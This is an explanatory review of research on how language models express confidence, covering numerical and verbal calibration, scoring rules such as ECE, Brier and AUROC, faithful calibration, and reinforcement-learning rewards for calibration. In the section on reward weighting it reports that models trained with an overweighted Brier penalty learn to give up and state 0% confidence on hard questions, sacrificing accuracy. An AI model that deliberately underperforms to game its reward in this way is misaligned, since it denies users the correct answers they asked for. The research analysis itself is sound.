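# Verbal and numerical calibration in language models: why hedges lag behind stated probabilities, and what transfers between them

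## What does it mean for a stated number or a hedge to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster sounds and how often the forecaster is right. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on many days and it rains on seven in ten of them, the service is calibrated at that level. The same standard applies to language models, which often make mistakes in fluent, assured prose, so readers need some signal of which answers to trust. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that a model could learn to give that signal as a number, such as "61%". Phrases such as "I think" and "I'm sure" have proved harder. When *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) adapted the same method to them, the model's use of the phrases was little better than chance.

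### Three ways to express confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France three times, and it answers Paris each time. It adds "80%" to the first answer and "Confidence: high" to the second, and it phrases the third as "I think it's Paris". These are different kinds of output, so a finding about one may not hold for the others, even though people might treat them as much the same in conversation.

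Numerical confidence is a probability that the model writes in its output, such as "80%". (Many papers call it "verbalized confidence", a term some of them also use for confidence expressed in words.) It is already on the same scale as accuracy, so anyone can check it without first deciding what it means.

A confidence label is a word, such as "high", that fills a slot reserved for confidence. Whoever designs the slot fixes the list of words and can attach a number to each. Lin and colleagues used five words running from "lowest" to "highest", assigned each an interval of width 0.2, and scored it at the midpoint, so "medium" counted as 0.5. Their model did slightly better when meaningless names replaced the five words, which suggests that a label works more like a code than like ordinary English.

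A hedge, such as "I think", is a phrase in ordinary prose that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. A certainty marker, such as "I'm sure", strengthens that commitment, and both are called epistemic markers. Speakers don't choose these phrases from a fixed list, and the phrase has to fit the sentence around it. It may also have nothing to do with doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", where "might" can simply be polite. People also hedge more when they address a manager or a teacher. Habits of speech affect numbers to some extent too, since speakers round them, and "65%" is often an approximation.

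Epistemic markers also differ in type. Zhou and colleagues drew on linguistics to classify fifty phrases, and four of their types matter most here.

| Type | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility shield | Lowers the speaker's commitment to the claim | "I think it's", "maybe it's" |
| Booster | Asserts certainty | "I'm certain it's", "undoubtedly it's" |
| Factive verb | Takes the truth of the claim for granted | "we know it's", "we realize it's" |
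| Evidential | Indicates where the information came from | "rumor says it's", "Wikipedia confirms it's" |

The difference between a booster and a factive verb appears when the claim is false. "He believes Madrid is the capital of France" is a normal thing to say about a confused person, but "He realizes Madrid is the capital of France" sounds wrong because "realizes" presupposes that Madrid is the capital. Evidentials can weaken a claim ("rumor says") or strengthen it ("Wikipedia confirms"). "Confirms" is also factive, so the types overlap. A single probability summarizes "maybe" fairly well, but it summarizes an evidential less well because it drops the source.

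### Probabilities inside the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the token probability. Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures how widely the model spreads probability across tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and one bit when two tokens have half each.

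Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce a particular wording, so they can be a poor measure of its confidence in a claim. Lin and colleagues point out that if a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even though nearly all of them make the same claim. For short answers, a partial remedy is to add up the probabilities the model assigns to the correct ("gold") answer and its accepted variants. Zhou and colleagues call this total probability-on-gold. For example, suppose a model is asked who wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and gives "Twain" a probability of 0.42 and "Clemens", the author's real surname, 0.13. The probability-on-gold is 0.42 + 0.13 = 0.55, which is above one half even though the probability of "Twain" alone is below it.

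The sum's accuracy depends on the list of variants, and nobody could list every variant of a long answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore used only questions with one-word answers in the model's vocabulary. Probability-on-gold also differs from the model's confidence in the answer it gives. If the model wrongly answers "Hemingway" with probability 0.9, the probability-on-gold is at most 0.1.

Researchers have three main ways to change how a model expresses confidence. Few-shot prompting adds worked examples to the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing the model's training on new examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a rule scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and similar tasks, a program can check the answers automatically. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues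 (2026), in *CALIBER*, reward well-placed confidence as well as correctness.

### Calibration, error and ranking

Let *p* be the confidence that a model states for an answer, and let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of *p*,

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid p) = p.$$

With a finite set of answers one can only approximate this test. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *n* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps according to the size of the bins:

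$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model states 90% confidence for fifty answers, of which 35 are correct, and 60% for another fifty, of which 30 are correct. Its accuracy is 70% in the first bin and 60% in the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, which is 0.1.

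The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

A stated 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected cost of stating *p* is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a model minimises its expected Brier score by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and the property makes the Brier score a natural training signal. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a reward that gives one point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), remains however well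 the model is calibrated, and it peaks at 0.25 when the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. One model can therefore have a worse Brier score than another merely because its answers' chances of being right were closer to 50%.

A model can also have low calibration error without its confidence being useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. Finlay and colleagues warn against relying on ECE alone for this reason. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), an estimator that always returned one value had a perfect ECE and a Brier score of 0.25 but ranked the answers no better than chance.

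A constant confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) interprets AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant therefore scores 0.5, the same as random ranking, and perfect separation scores 1.

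AUROC depends only on how a model's stated confidences rank its answers. A model that states 90% for every correct answer and 80% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but at 50% accuracy its ECE is 0.45. This is easy to fix by relabelling 90% as 100% and 80% as 0%. Relabelling can't separate correct answers from wrong ones if a model states the same confidence for all of them.

Training can also improve a model's calibration while making its confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on confidence targets built from its own record of right and wrong answers. On general reasoning tasks outside the mathematics it had trained on, ECE fell from 46.9% to 25.5%, but AUROC also fell, from 65.7% to 61.2%.

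### From a hedge to a number

These formulas take only numbers, so someone must assign a probability to a word like "probably" before scoring it. A table that assigns probabilities to a set of epistemic markers is called a marker dictionary.

Suppose a model attaches "probably" to ten answers and six of them are correct. The word is perfectly calibrated under a dictionary that maps "probably" to 0.6, but overconfident by 0.2 on the same answers under one that maps it to 0.8. A result about the calibration of hedges therefore always depends on the dictionary, unlike a result about "80%".

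Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list the common ways to assign a probability to a hedge: taking it from human ratings, learning it from a small set of answers, or asking another language model to judge the phrase in context. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses one fixed map both to turn probabilities into phrases for training and to turn the trained model's phrases back into probabilities for scoring.

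*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates each marker's value from the model's record. It defines "marker confidence" as the share of answers containing a marker that are correct, so "probably" would have a value of 0.6 in the example above. These values necessarily match the model's accuracy on the answers used to calculate them. The paper therefore calculates them on one set of questions and tests whether they hold on another.

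The choice matters because people and models can read the same phrase very differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), people put "very likely" at 0.853 and GPT-4o put it at 0.355. One value per phrase may also be too crude. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) represents each phrase as a distribution over probabilities and extends ECE to handle it. A bare answer such as "It's Paris" sounds confident without any marker, and Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, give the absence of a marker its own entry in the dictionary.

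### Factual and faithful calibration

The standard so far has been factual calibration, in which expressed confidence matches how often the answers are correct. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed another standard, faithful calibration, in which expressed confidence matches the model's intrinsic confidence. Intrinsic confidence is how certain the model is about a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

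To estimate intrinsic confidence, they sample twenty further answers to the same question and take the share that do not contradict the original. For the words, they use decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim judging only by how the response puts it. A response with *N* claims then gets the score

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_j - \text{intrinsic confidence}_j\bigr|.$$

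*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with the response "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes two claims and hedges only the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first claim scores 1 on both measures, "possibly" conveys 0.5, and eighteen of the twenty samples agree on 1961. The gap is then 0 for the first claim and 0.4 for the second, so the faithfulness of the response is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. It is below 1 because the response hedges a claim that the model repeats quite consistently.

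The two standards conflict when a model is consistently wrong. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels. If it repeats the falsehood in all twenty samples, its intrinsic confidence is 1, so stating the claim without a hedge is perfectly faithful, but its factual calibration is as bad as possible. Adding "but I'm really not sure" would improve factual calibration but misrepresent the model's confidence.

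Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness in such a case, partly on grounds of honesty and partly for a practical reason. A model that cannot tell its true claims from its false ones could meet the factual standard only by hedging them all equally, which is the useless constant again, whereas its intrinsic confidence is in principle always available to it. One objection is that a person about to act on an answer needs to know whether it is true, and gets no warning when the model faithfully expresses confidence in a false one. Progress on one standard also does not guarantee progress on the other. The *MetaFaith* experiments found that techniques for factual calibration can make faithful calibration worse.

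Average faithfulness can reward a model that never hedges. Such a model has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its average faithfulness equals its average intrinsic confidence, and it would score well if it were very consistent. Yona and colleagues correct for this with conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), a metric that weights all levels of intrinsic confidence equally. A model that never hedges gets a cMFG of 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

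Decisiveness still depends on how a reader interprets the words. Liu and Cohan instead assign each marker the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences in which the model uses it. A model might write "perhaps" mainly when its intrinsic confidence is high. That would mislead anyone who reads "perhaps" in the ordinary way, but if the model used the word this way consistently, a program could still recover that confidence from the marker's average.

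## How do language models learn to state calibrated numbers?

Examples of human confidence are a poor guide to how confident a model should be, because people and models find different questions hard. Lin and colleagues therefore gave the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 thousands of arithmetic questions, measured how often it answered each kind correctly, and fine-tuned it to write that percentage after its answer. Arithmetic suited this method because GPT-3 was much worse at it than people are, so copying human expressions of confidence would not have made it calibrated.

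### Labels from the model's own record

The questions come from CalibratedMath, a suite of 21 tasks such as addition, rounding, finding remainders and naming prime numbers. Each task has sub-tasks that differ in how many digits the numbers have and how they are formatted ("1000" or "1,000"). GPT-3's accuracy varied widely between sub-tasks, so a single confidence level could not be calibrated for all of them.

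For training, Lin and colleagues sampled 100 questions from every sub-task that involved addition or subtraction, about 10,000 in all, and kept GPT-3's answers whether right or wrong. They labeled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task. If the model got 44% of a sub-task's questions right, all 100 answers were labeled "44%". The answers stayed fixed, so training could change only the stated confidence.

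These labels are right on average but can be wrong for a particular question. GPT-3 would probably answer 10 × 10 correctly, but that answer would get a low label because the model did poorly on two-digit multiplication overall. Training on the labels can also erase correct differences between a model's stated probabilities. Suppose a sub-task has two questions and the model answers only one correctly, so both answers are labeled 50%. A model that stated 100% for the correct answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score, but further training on the labels would pull both numbers back to 50%. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this after about 2,700 examples, when the model was still getting closer to its labels but its Brier score on the training questions had stopped improving. They therefore ended training there.

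They then tested the model on two sets of unfamiliar questions. Multiply-divide questions have one correct answer and are somewhat harder than the training questions. Multi-answer questions, such as "Name any prime number below 208", have many correct answers. These were much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy was 65%, against 21% on the training tasks. To be calibrated on them, the model had to state much higher probabilities than it had usually seen in training.

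### Stated numbers against token probabilities

Lin and colleagues compared the stated numbers with three alternatives. The answer probability is the token probability of GPT-3's answer, with no extra training. For the "True" probability, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to write "True" or "False" after each answer and took the probability of "True" as its confidence. The constant is a single value used for every question, the one that scored best on the training set. The table shows squared error, which is the Brier score, and calibration error, which is like ECE except that each bin holds the same number of answers. Both are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

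| Source of confidence | Multi-answer, squared error | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, squared error | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer probability | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| "True" probability | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

The stated numbers clearly did best on Multi-answer, where difficulty changed most. They were still too low on average, but much less so than the token probabilities. On Multiply-divide, the stated numbers did worse than both token-probability methods. Their squared error was no better than the constant's, and their calibration error was more than twice as high. The constant has an advantage there because overall accuracy is close to that of the training set. Even so, the paper's claim that the numbers generalize well to both sets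 seems generous for Multiply-divide.

GPT-3 could also learn the task from examples in its prompt. Lin and colleagues drew a fresh random set of up to 50 training examples for each test question, because with a fixed set the model tended to copy the confidence in the last example. Calibration began to improve at about 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to that of the fine-tuned model. In this few-shot test, however, they scored the probability-weighted average of GPT-3's five most probable tokens rather than the number it wrote. If the model split its probability equally between "50%" and "70%", for example, its confidence would be scored as 60%. The method therefore used some information that a reader of the output would not see.

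Prompts with fewer examples have given mixed results with recent models. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of three-example prompts on three open-weight models. The examples slightly improved all three models' Brier scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but worsened them on trivia questions from TriviaQA, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.246 to 0.272. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since GPT-3 began to improve only at 25 examples, but it suggests that a handful of examples is not a dependable way to calibrate a model.

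### The same training with arbitrary names

Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-3 writing a word in the confidence slot. They used the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" throughout, because meaningless names had done very slightly better than the scale from "lowest" to "highest". The "words" scores in the next table are for these names. The table covers both the original training on addition and subtraction and a reversed run, in which GPT-3 trained on Multiply-divide and the addition and subtraction questions became a test set.

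| Trained on | Tested on | Numbers, squared error | Words, squared error | Numbers, calibration error | Words, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Multi-answer | 22.0 | 29.0 | 16.4 | 24.0 |
| Add-subtract | Multiply-divide | 15.5 | 12.7 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Multiply-divide | Add-subtract | 17.0 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Multiply-divide | Multi-answer | 36.3 | 30.5 | 40.7 | 30.2 |

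Words do better than numbers in three of the four comparisons. The exception, Multi-answer after the original training, has the largest gap in squared error, at seven points. The coarseness of the five-word scale can explain at most one of those points. Each word stands for the midpoint of an interval 0.2 wide, so a correctly chosen word is never more than 0.1 from the sub-task's accuracy. By the formula for the expected Brier score, that adds at most 0.1² = 0.01, or one point on the table's scale. Part of the gap arose because GPT-3 had to choose a single word. When Lin and colleagues averaged over its most probable words, the error fell from 29.0 to 26.0.

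In the reversed run, both formats did badly on Multi-answer. GPT-3 had rarely answered the Multiply-divide questions correctly, so few training labels were above 50%, but most Multi-answer tasks called for such labels. Lin and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model could state only numbers that appeared in its training data. The five-word format may have done less badly because each word covers a wider range and appears in more examples, though they did not test this. They also did not report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

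In the experiment, GPT-3 learned to rank symbols such as "sam" and "matt" by level of confidence, though their ordinary meanings have nothing to do with confidence, and it applied the ranking to new kinds of question. A model's trouble with hedges therefore cannot come simply from having to write a word instead of a digit.

The experiment with names such as "John" leaves open whether a model could learn to hedge in prose. "John" always came after the answer and was one of only five possible words. "I think" usually comes before the answer and is one of many possible phrasings, including no hedge at all, and the model already has habits of using it from its training text. The amount of training differed too. GPT-3 learned the names by fine-tuning on thousands of examples, and the few-shot prompt that Lin and colleagues print contains percentages, not words.

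### What the model drew on

GPT-3 might have learned to be calibrated by a shortcut, such as giving low confidence whenever a question contains large numbers. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to predict GPT-3's accuracy from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its squared error was 29.7 on Multi-answer and 17.7 on Multiply-divide, worse than GPT-3's stated numbers on both sets. This is stronger evidence against a shortcut than the paper's own comparison, which uses the confidence GPT-3 expressed in words. That had a squared error of 29.0 on Multi-answer, nearly the same as the baseline, and 12.7 on Multiply-divide.

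GPT-3 also did not seem to be merely writing out its token probabilities. If it had been, the stated confidence and the answer probability should have done well and badly on the same sub-tasks, but on Multiply-divide the correlation was only moderate. The correlation between confidence stated in words and confidence stated in numbers was high, which suggests that both formats expressed much the same estimate.

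Lin and colleagues proposed that GPT-3 already had information about its likely errors and that training taught it to express that information. They tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that used embeddings (a model's internal representations of text as lists of numbers) to predict whether each answer was correct. The probe's squared error was 31.2 on Multi-answer and 14.0 on Multiply-divide, only a little better than the 34.1 and 15.3 for a constant prediction. The embeddings also came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning. The few-shot result may be better evidence, because fifty examples cover so few of the possible questions that GPT-3 could hardly have learned from them alone what makes a question difficult.

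Later work supports the proposal. In the TriviaQA test described in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, a probe on Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.116, less than half that of the model's stated numbers. The probe had the advantage of learning from graded answers, but it could not have scored so well unless the model's internal state held useful information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares a model's internal processing before and after calibration training and reports a similar result. The model already had a weak confidence signal, and training mostly changed how the last stages of processing turned that signal into a stated number. Before training, the model stated high confidence in most of its wrong answers, but afterwards it usually stated low confidence when it was wrong.

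### Why a Brier reward favours the true probability

Lin and colleagues called their own approach "less principled and flexible" than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, and chose it because OpenAI's interface made it easier. Its main weakness is that it needs labels for how likely each answer is to be right. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewarding Doubt* that nobody can observe this true chance, so the labels must be approximations, and their quality limits what the model can learn. A scoring rule needs only the outcome, because the model states a number, a program checks the answer, and the reward is calculated from both.

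Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually rewards correctness alone, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and stating 100% confidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from this reward and call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". With *p* for the stated confidence and *c* for correctness, as before, the reward is

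$$R = c - (p - c)^2.$$

If the answer's true chance of being right is *q*, the first term is worth *q* on average. The expected Brier penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - (p-q)^2 - q(1-q) = q^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. For any given answer, the model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. That reward is *q*², which rises with *q*, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

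The correctness term is essential because, without it, the same answer averages at best −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns a perfect 0. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Brier score alone in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets.

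The weight given to the Brier penalty relative to the correctness reward also matters. If that weight is *k*, an honest report earns *q* − *kq*(1 − *q*) on average. This rises with *q* over the whole range only if *k* is at most 1, the weight in RLCR. At *k* = 2 it equals *q*(2*q* − 1), which is negative whenever *q* is below one half, so the model gains by giving up and stating 0% on any question it will probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues observed this on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Compared with training on correctness alone, a weight of 2 cut accuracy from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones, where a weight of 1 gave 20.3%. The effect varied across mathematics datasets, with a weight of 2 doing almost no harm on one and reducing accuracy nearly to zero on another.

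The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, gives log *p* for a right answer and log(1 − *p*) for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated probability of being right. But its penalties have no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues show that no fixed reward for correctness can offset them when an answer is very unlikely to be right. Tan and colleagues found that reducing the logarithmic score's weight to about 0.19 preserved accuracy. At that weight, giving up has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

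### Results of training on a scoring rule

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, which gave the model reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then its confidence. The researchers then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

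| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on HotpotQA with only a correctness reward scored as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its accuracy was 63%, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, and its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was nearly the same.

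The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. An RLCR model that skipped the analysis still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, while asking the correctness-trained model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 was still large. When asked the same question repeatedly, it sometimes gave high confidence to incompatible answers, so that its confidences added up to more than 100%.

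Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the logarithmic score and found a different way to avoid the incentive to answer wrongly. Their model answers first, and the reward then applies only to its confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, while the answer stays fixed. On TriviaQA, this training lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, with no change in accuracy. Without further training, the model's ECE also fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions. On commonsense questions, ECE stayed near 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639.

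Researchers disagree about whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that in an overconfident model, the changes that most improve accuracy tend to worsen calibration, and those that most improve calibration tend to reduce accuracy. Their alternative rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. On five mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy was 4.3% higher than RLCR's and matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the derivation above, which identifies the best possible behaviour but does not guarantee that training will reach it. But when Wang and colleagues reran the methods on the same base model, Qwen3-8B, RLCR averaged 65.3% on mathematics, slightly above both ordinary reinforcement learning (64.2%) and Ma and colleagues' method (64.7%). Any loss of accuracy therefore seems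 to depend on the details of training.

The same rerun found a smaller gain in calibration than Damani and colleagues had. RLCR lowered ECE from 34.4% to 14.5% on mathematics and from 46.9% to 31.2% on other kinds of question. Wang and colleagues trace the remaining error to the numbers the model states before reinforcement learning begins. Fewer than 5% of its responses stated a confidence below 50%, and reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. They prove that the pressure to state a particular number more often is proportional to how often the model already states it, so a suitable but rare number becomes more common only slowly. The trained model still used a few high values for most answers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

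Their remedy, CalibSFT, is to fine-tune the model on examples spread across the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. They tested it with confidence labels as well as numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to target faithful calibration instead of agreement between confidence and correctness.

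## What happened when the same few-shot method was used to teach hedges?

Zhou and colleagues showed GPT-3 48 questions with their answers, adding a phrase such as "I think" to the answers to which GPT-3 had assigned lower probabilities. They then tested whether it would hedge its own uncertain answers. Its choices were close to random. The answers it hedged were wrong somewhat more often than those it did not hedge, but the answers it marked as certain were right no more often than the rest. The experiment was small, and parts of its design could have produced a low score even if phrases are no harder to learn than numbers.

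### From percentages to phrases

The method came from Lin and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 a prompt with 50 arithmetic examples and found that this calibrated its stated percentages almost as well as fine-tuning did. Zhou and colleagues used the same 175-billion-parameter model, but with trivia instead of arithmetic and phrases instead of percentages.

They recorded GPT-3's probability-on-gold for each question and put together 48 examples with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, about five in each band of 0.1. GPT-3 answers most questions of this kind correctly, so a random sample would have contained few uncertain cases. One version of the prompt taught hedges and the other taught certainty markers. In each version, an example got either a phrase or nothing, depending on whether its probability-on-gold was above or below 0.5. The table shows the rule with invented probabilities.

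| Question | Probability-on-gold | Hedge version | Certainty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.9 | "Paris." | "Paris. Undoubtedly." |
| Capital of Australia | 0.2 | "Canberra. I think." | "Canberra." |

After the 48 examples, GPT-3 received a new question and wrote its own answer, with or without the phrase. The test used 100 questions from TriviaQA.

Zhou and colleagues never put hedges and certainty markers in the same prompt, because they wanted to isolate the effect of each. As a result, an answer with no such phrase signals confidence in the hedge version, as it does in ordinary English, but doubt in the certainty version. GPT-3 therefore had to pick up a convention in the certainty version that few speakers follow. This may partly explain why certainty markers did worse, though the experiment can't separate this from other explanations.

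### Choosing the threshold and the phrases

Before the main test, Zhou and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a small scale. They also tried ordering the examples by rising probability-on-gold, by falling probability-on-gold, and at random. GPT-3's accuracy stayed at about 83% whatever the threshold, and the order made little difference. They chose random order because it was simplest, and a threshold of 0.5, which puts the phrase on half of the examples. At 0.9, only about five of the 48 examples would have had a certainty marker.

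They describe these trials in terms of accuracy and give no calibration scores for the other thresholds, so a different threshold might have worked better for teaching the phrases without anyone noticing.

The researchers tested five hedges and five certainty markers. The hedges were "I think", "It could be", "I suppose", "But I would need to double check" and "But I wouldn't put money on it". The certainty markers were "Undoubtedly", "With 100% confidence", "We know it", "Evidently" and "It must be". "I'm sure", which they use to explain the method, was not among them. They chose phrases that had been associated with high accuracy in an earlier experiment, in which they inserted phrases into the questions. They left out phrases that name a source, such as "Wikipedia says", because GPT-3 might have cited sources falsely.

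The examples used the same 50% cutoff for all ten phrases, which fits some of them badly. "With 100% confidence" followed any answer that GPT-3 had given more than a 50% chance. "I think" appeared only below 50%, though a person might well say it at 70%. These phrases had appeared many times in GPT-3's training text with their ordinary meanings, which the 48 examples had to override. A percentage doesn't need this adjustment, since "55%" can go on an answer with a 55% chance of being right.

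### Accuracy with and without the phrase

The simplest way to check whether the phrase carried any information about the answer is to compare GPT-3's results with and without it. The table gives the accuracy in each case, along with the average entropy of GPT-3's predictions, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more alternatives.

| Version of the prompt | Measure | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
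|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Accuracy | 73.8% | 82.9% |
| Certainty marker | Accuracy | 79.9% | 78.9% |
| Hedge | Entropy | 0.699 | 0.522 |
| Certainty marker | Entropy | 0.461 | 0.617 |

In a control condition without phrases, accuracy was 78% and entropy was 0.541. Teaching the phrases therefore did not make the answers worse, at least when the phrase came after the answer, as it did in these results. (Accuracy was much lower when the phrase came first.)

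Zhou and colleagues found that hedged answers were nine percentage points less likely to be right, a statistically significant difference. A reader who checked only those answers would have caught some extra errors, but nearly three-quarters of the answers checked would have been correct. Answers with a certainty marker such as "Undoubtedly" were only one point more likely to be right, which was not significant, so readers had no good reason to trust them more.

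The nine-point difference is less secure than its significance suggests. If it came from 100 answers, it would be only about 1.1 times its standard error, even with the hedges split evenly, and significance usually requires about 2. It could reach 2 only if the test pooled the answers from all five phrases, about 500 in total. Those answers are not independent, because each of the 100 questions appears five times.

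The comparison between hedges and certainty markers is weaker still. The two effects differ by about eight points, which is only about 1.6 standard errors even with 500 answers in each version, treated as independent and half of them carrying the phrase. So the results do not show that GPT-3 used hedges better than certainty markers, even though only one effect is significant.

### Scoring each decision

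Zhou and colleagues also scored GPT-3's individual decisions. The correct decision in the hedge version was to hedge whenever GPT-3's most probable token had a probability below 0.5, and in the certainty version it was to add the certainty phrase whenever that probability was above 0.5.

The score they used is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall. For hedges, precision is the share of GPT-3's hedged answers that called for a hedge. Recall is the share of the answers calling for a hedge that got one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

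$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for the answers that should have the phrase and one for those that should not, so the rarer kind of answer counts as much as the common kind. A perfect score is 1.

The best hedge scored 0.56 and the best certainty marker 0.53. On average, hedges scored 0.52 and certainty markers 0.49. Zhou and colleagues give 0.45 as the score for random guessing on the same questions and describe the results as close to it.

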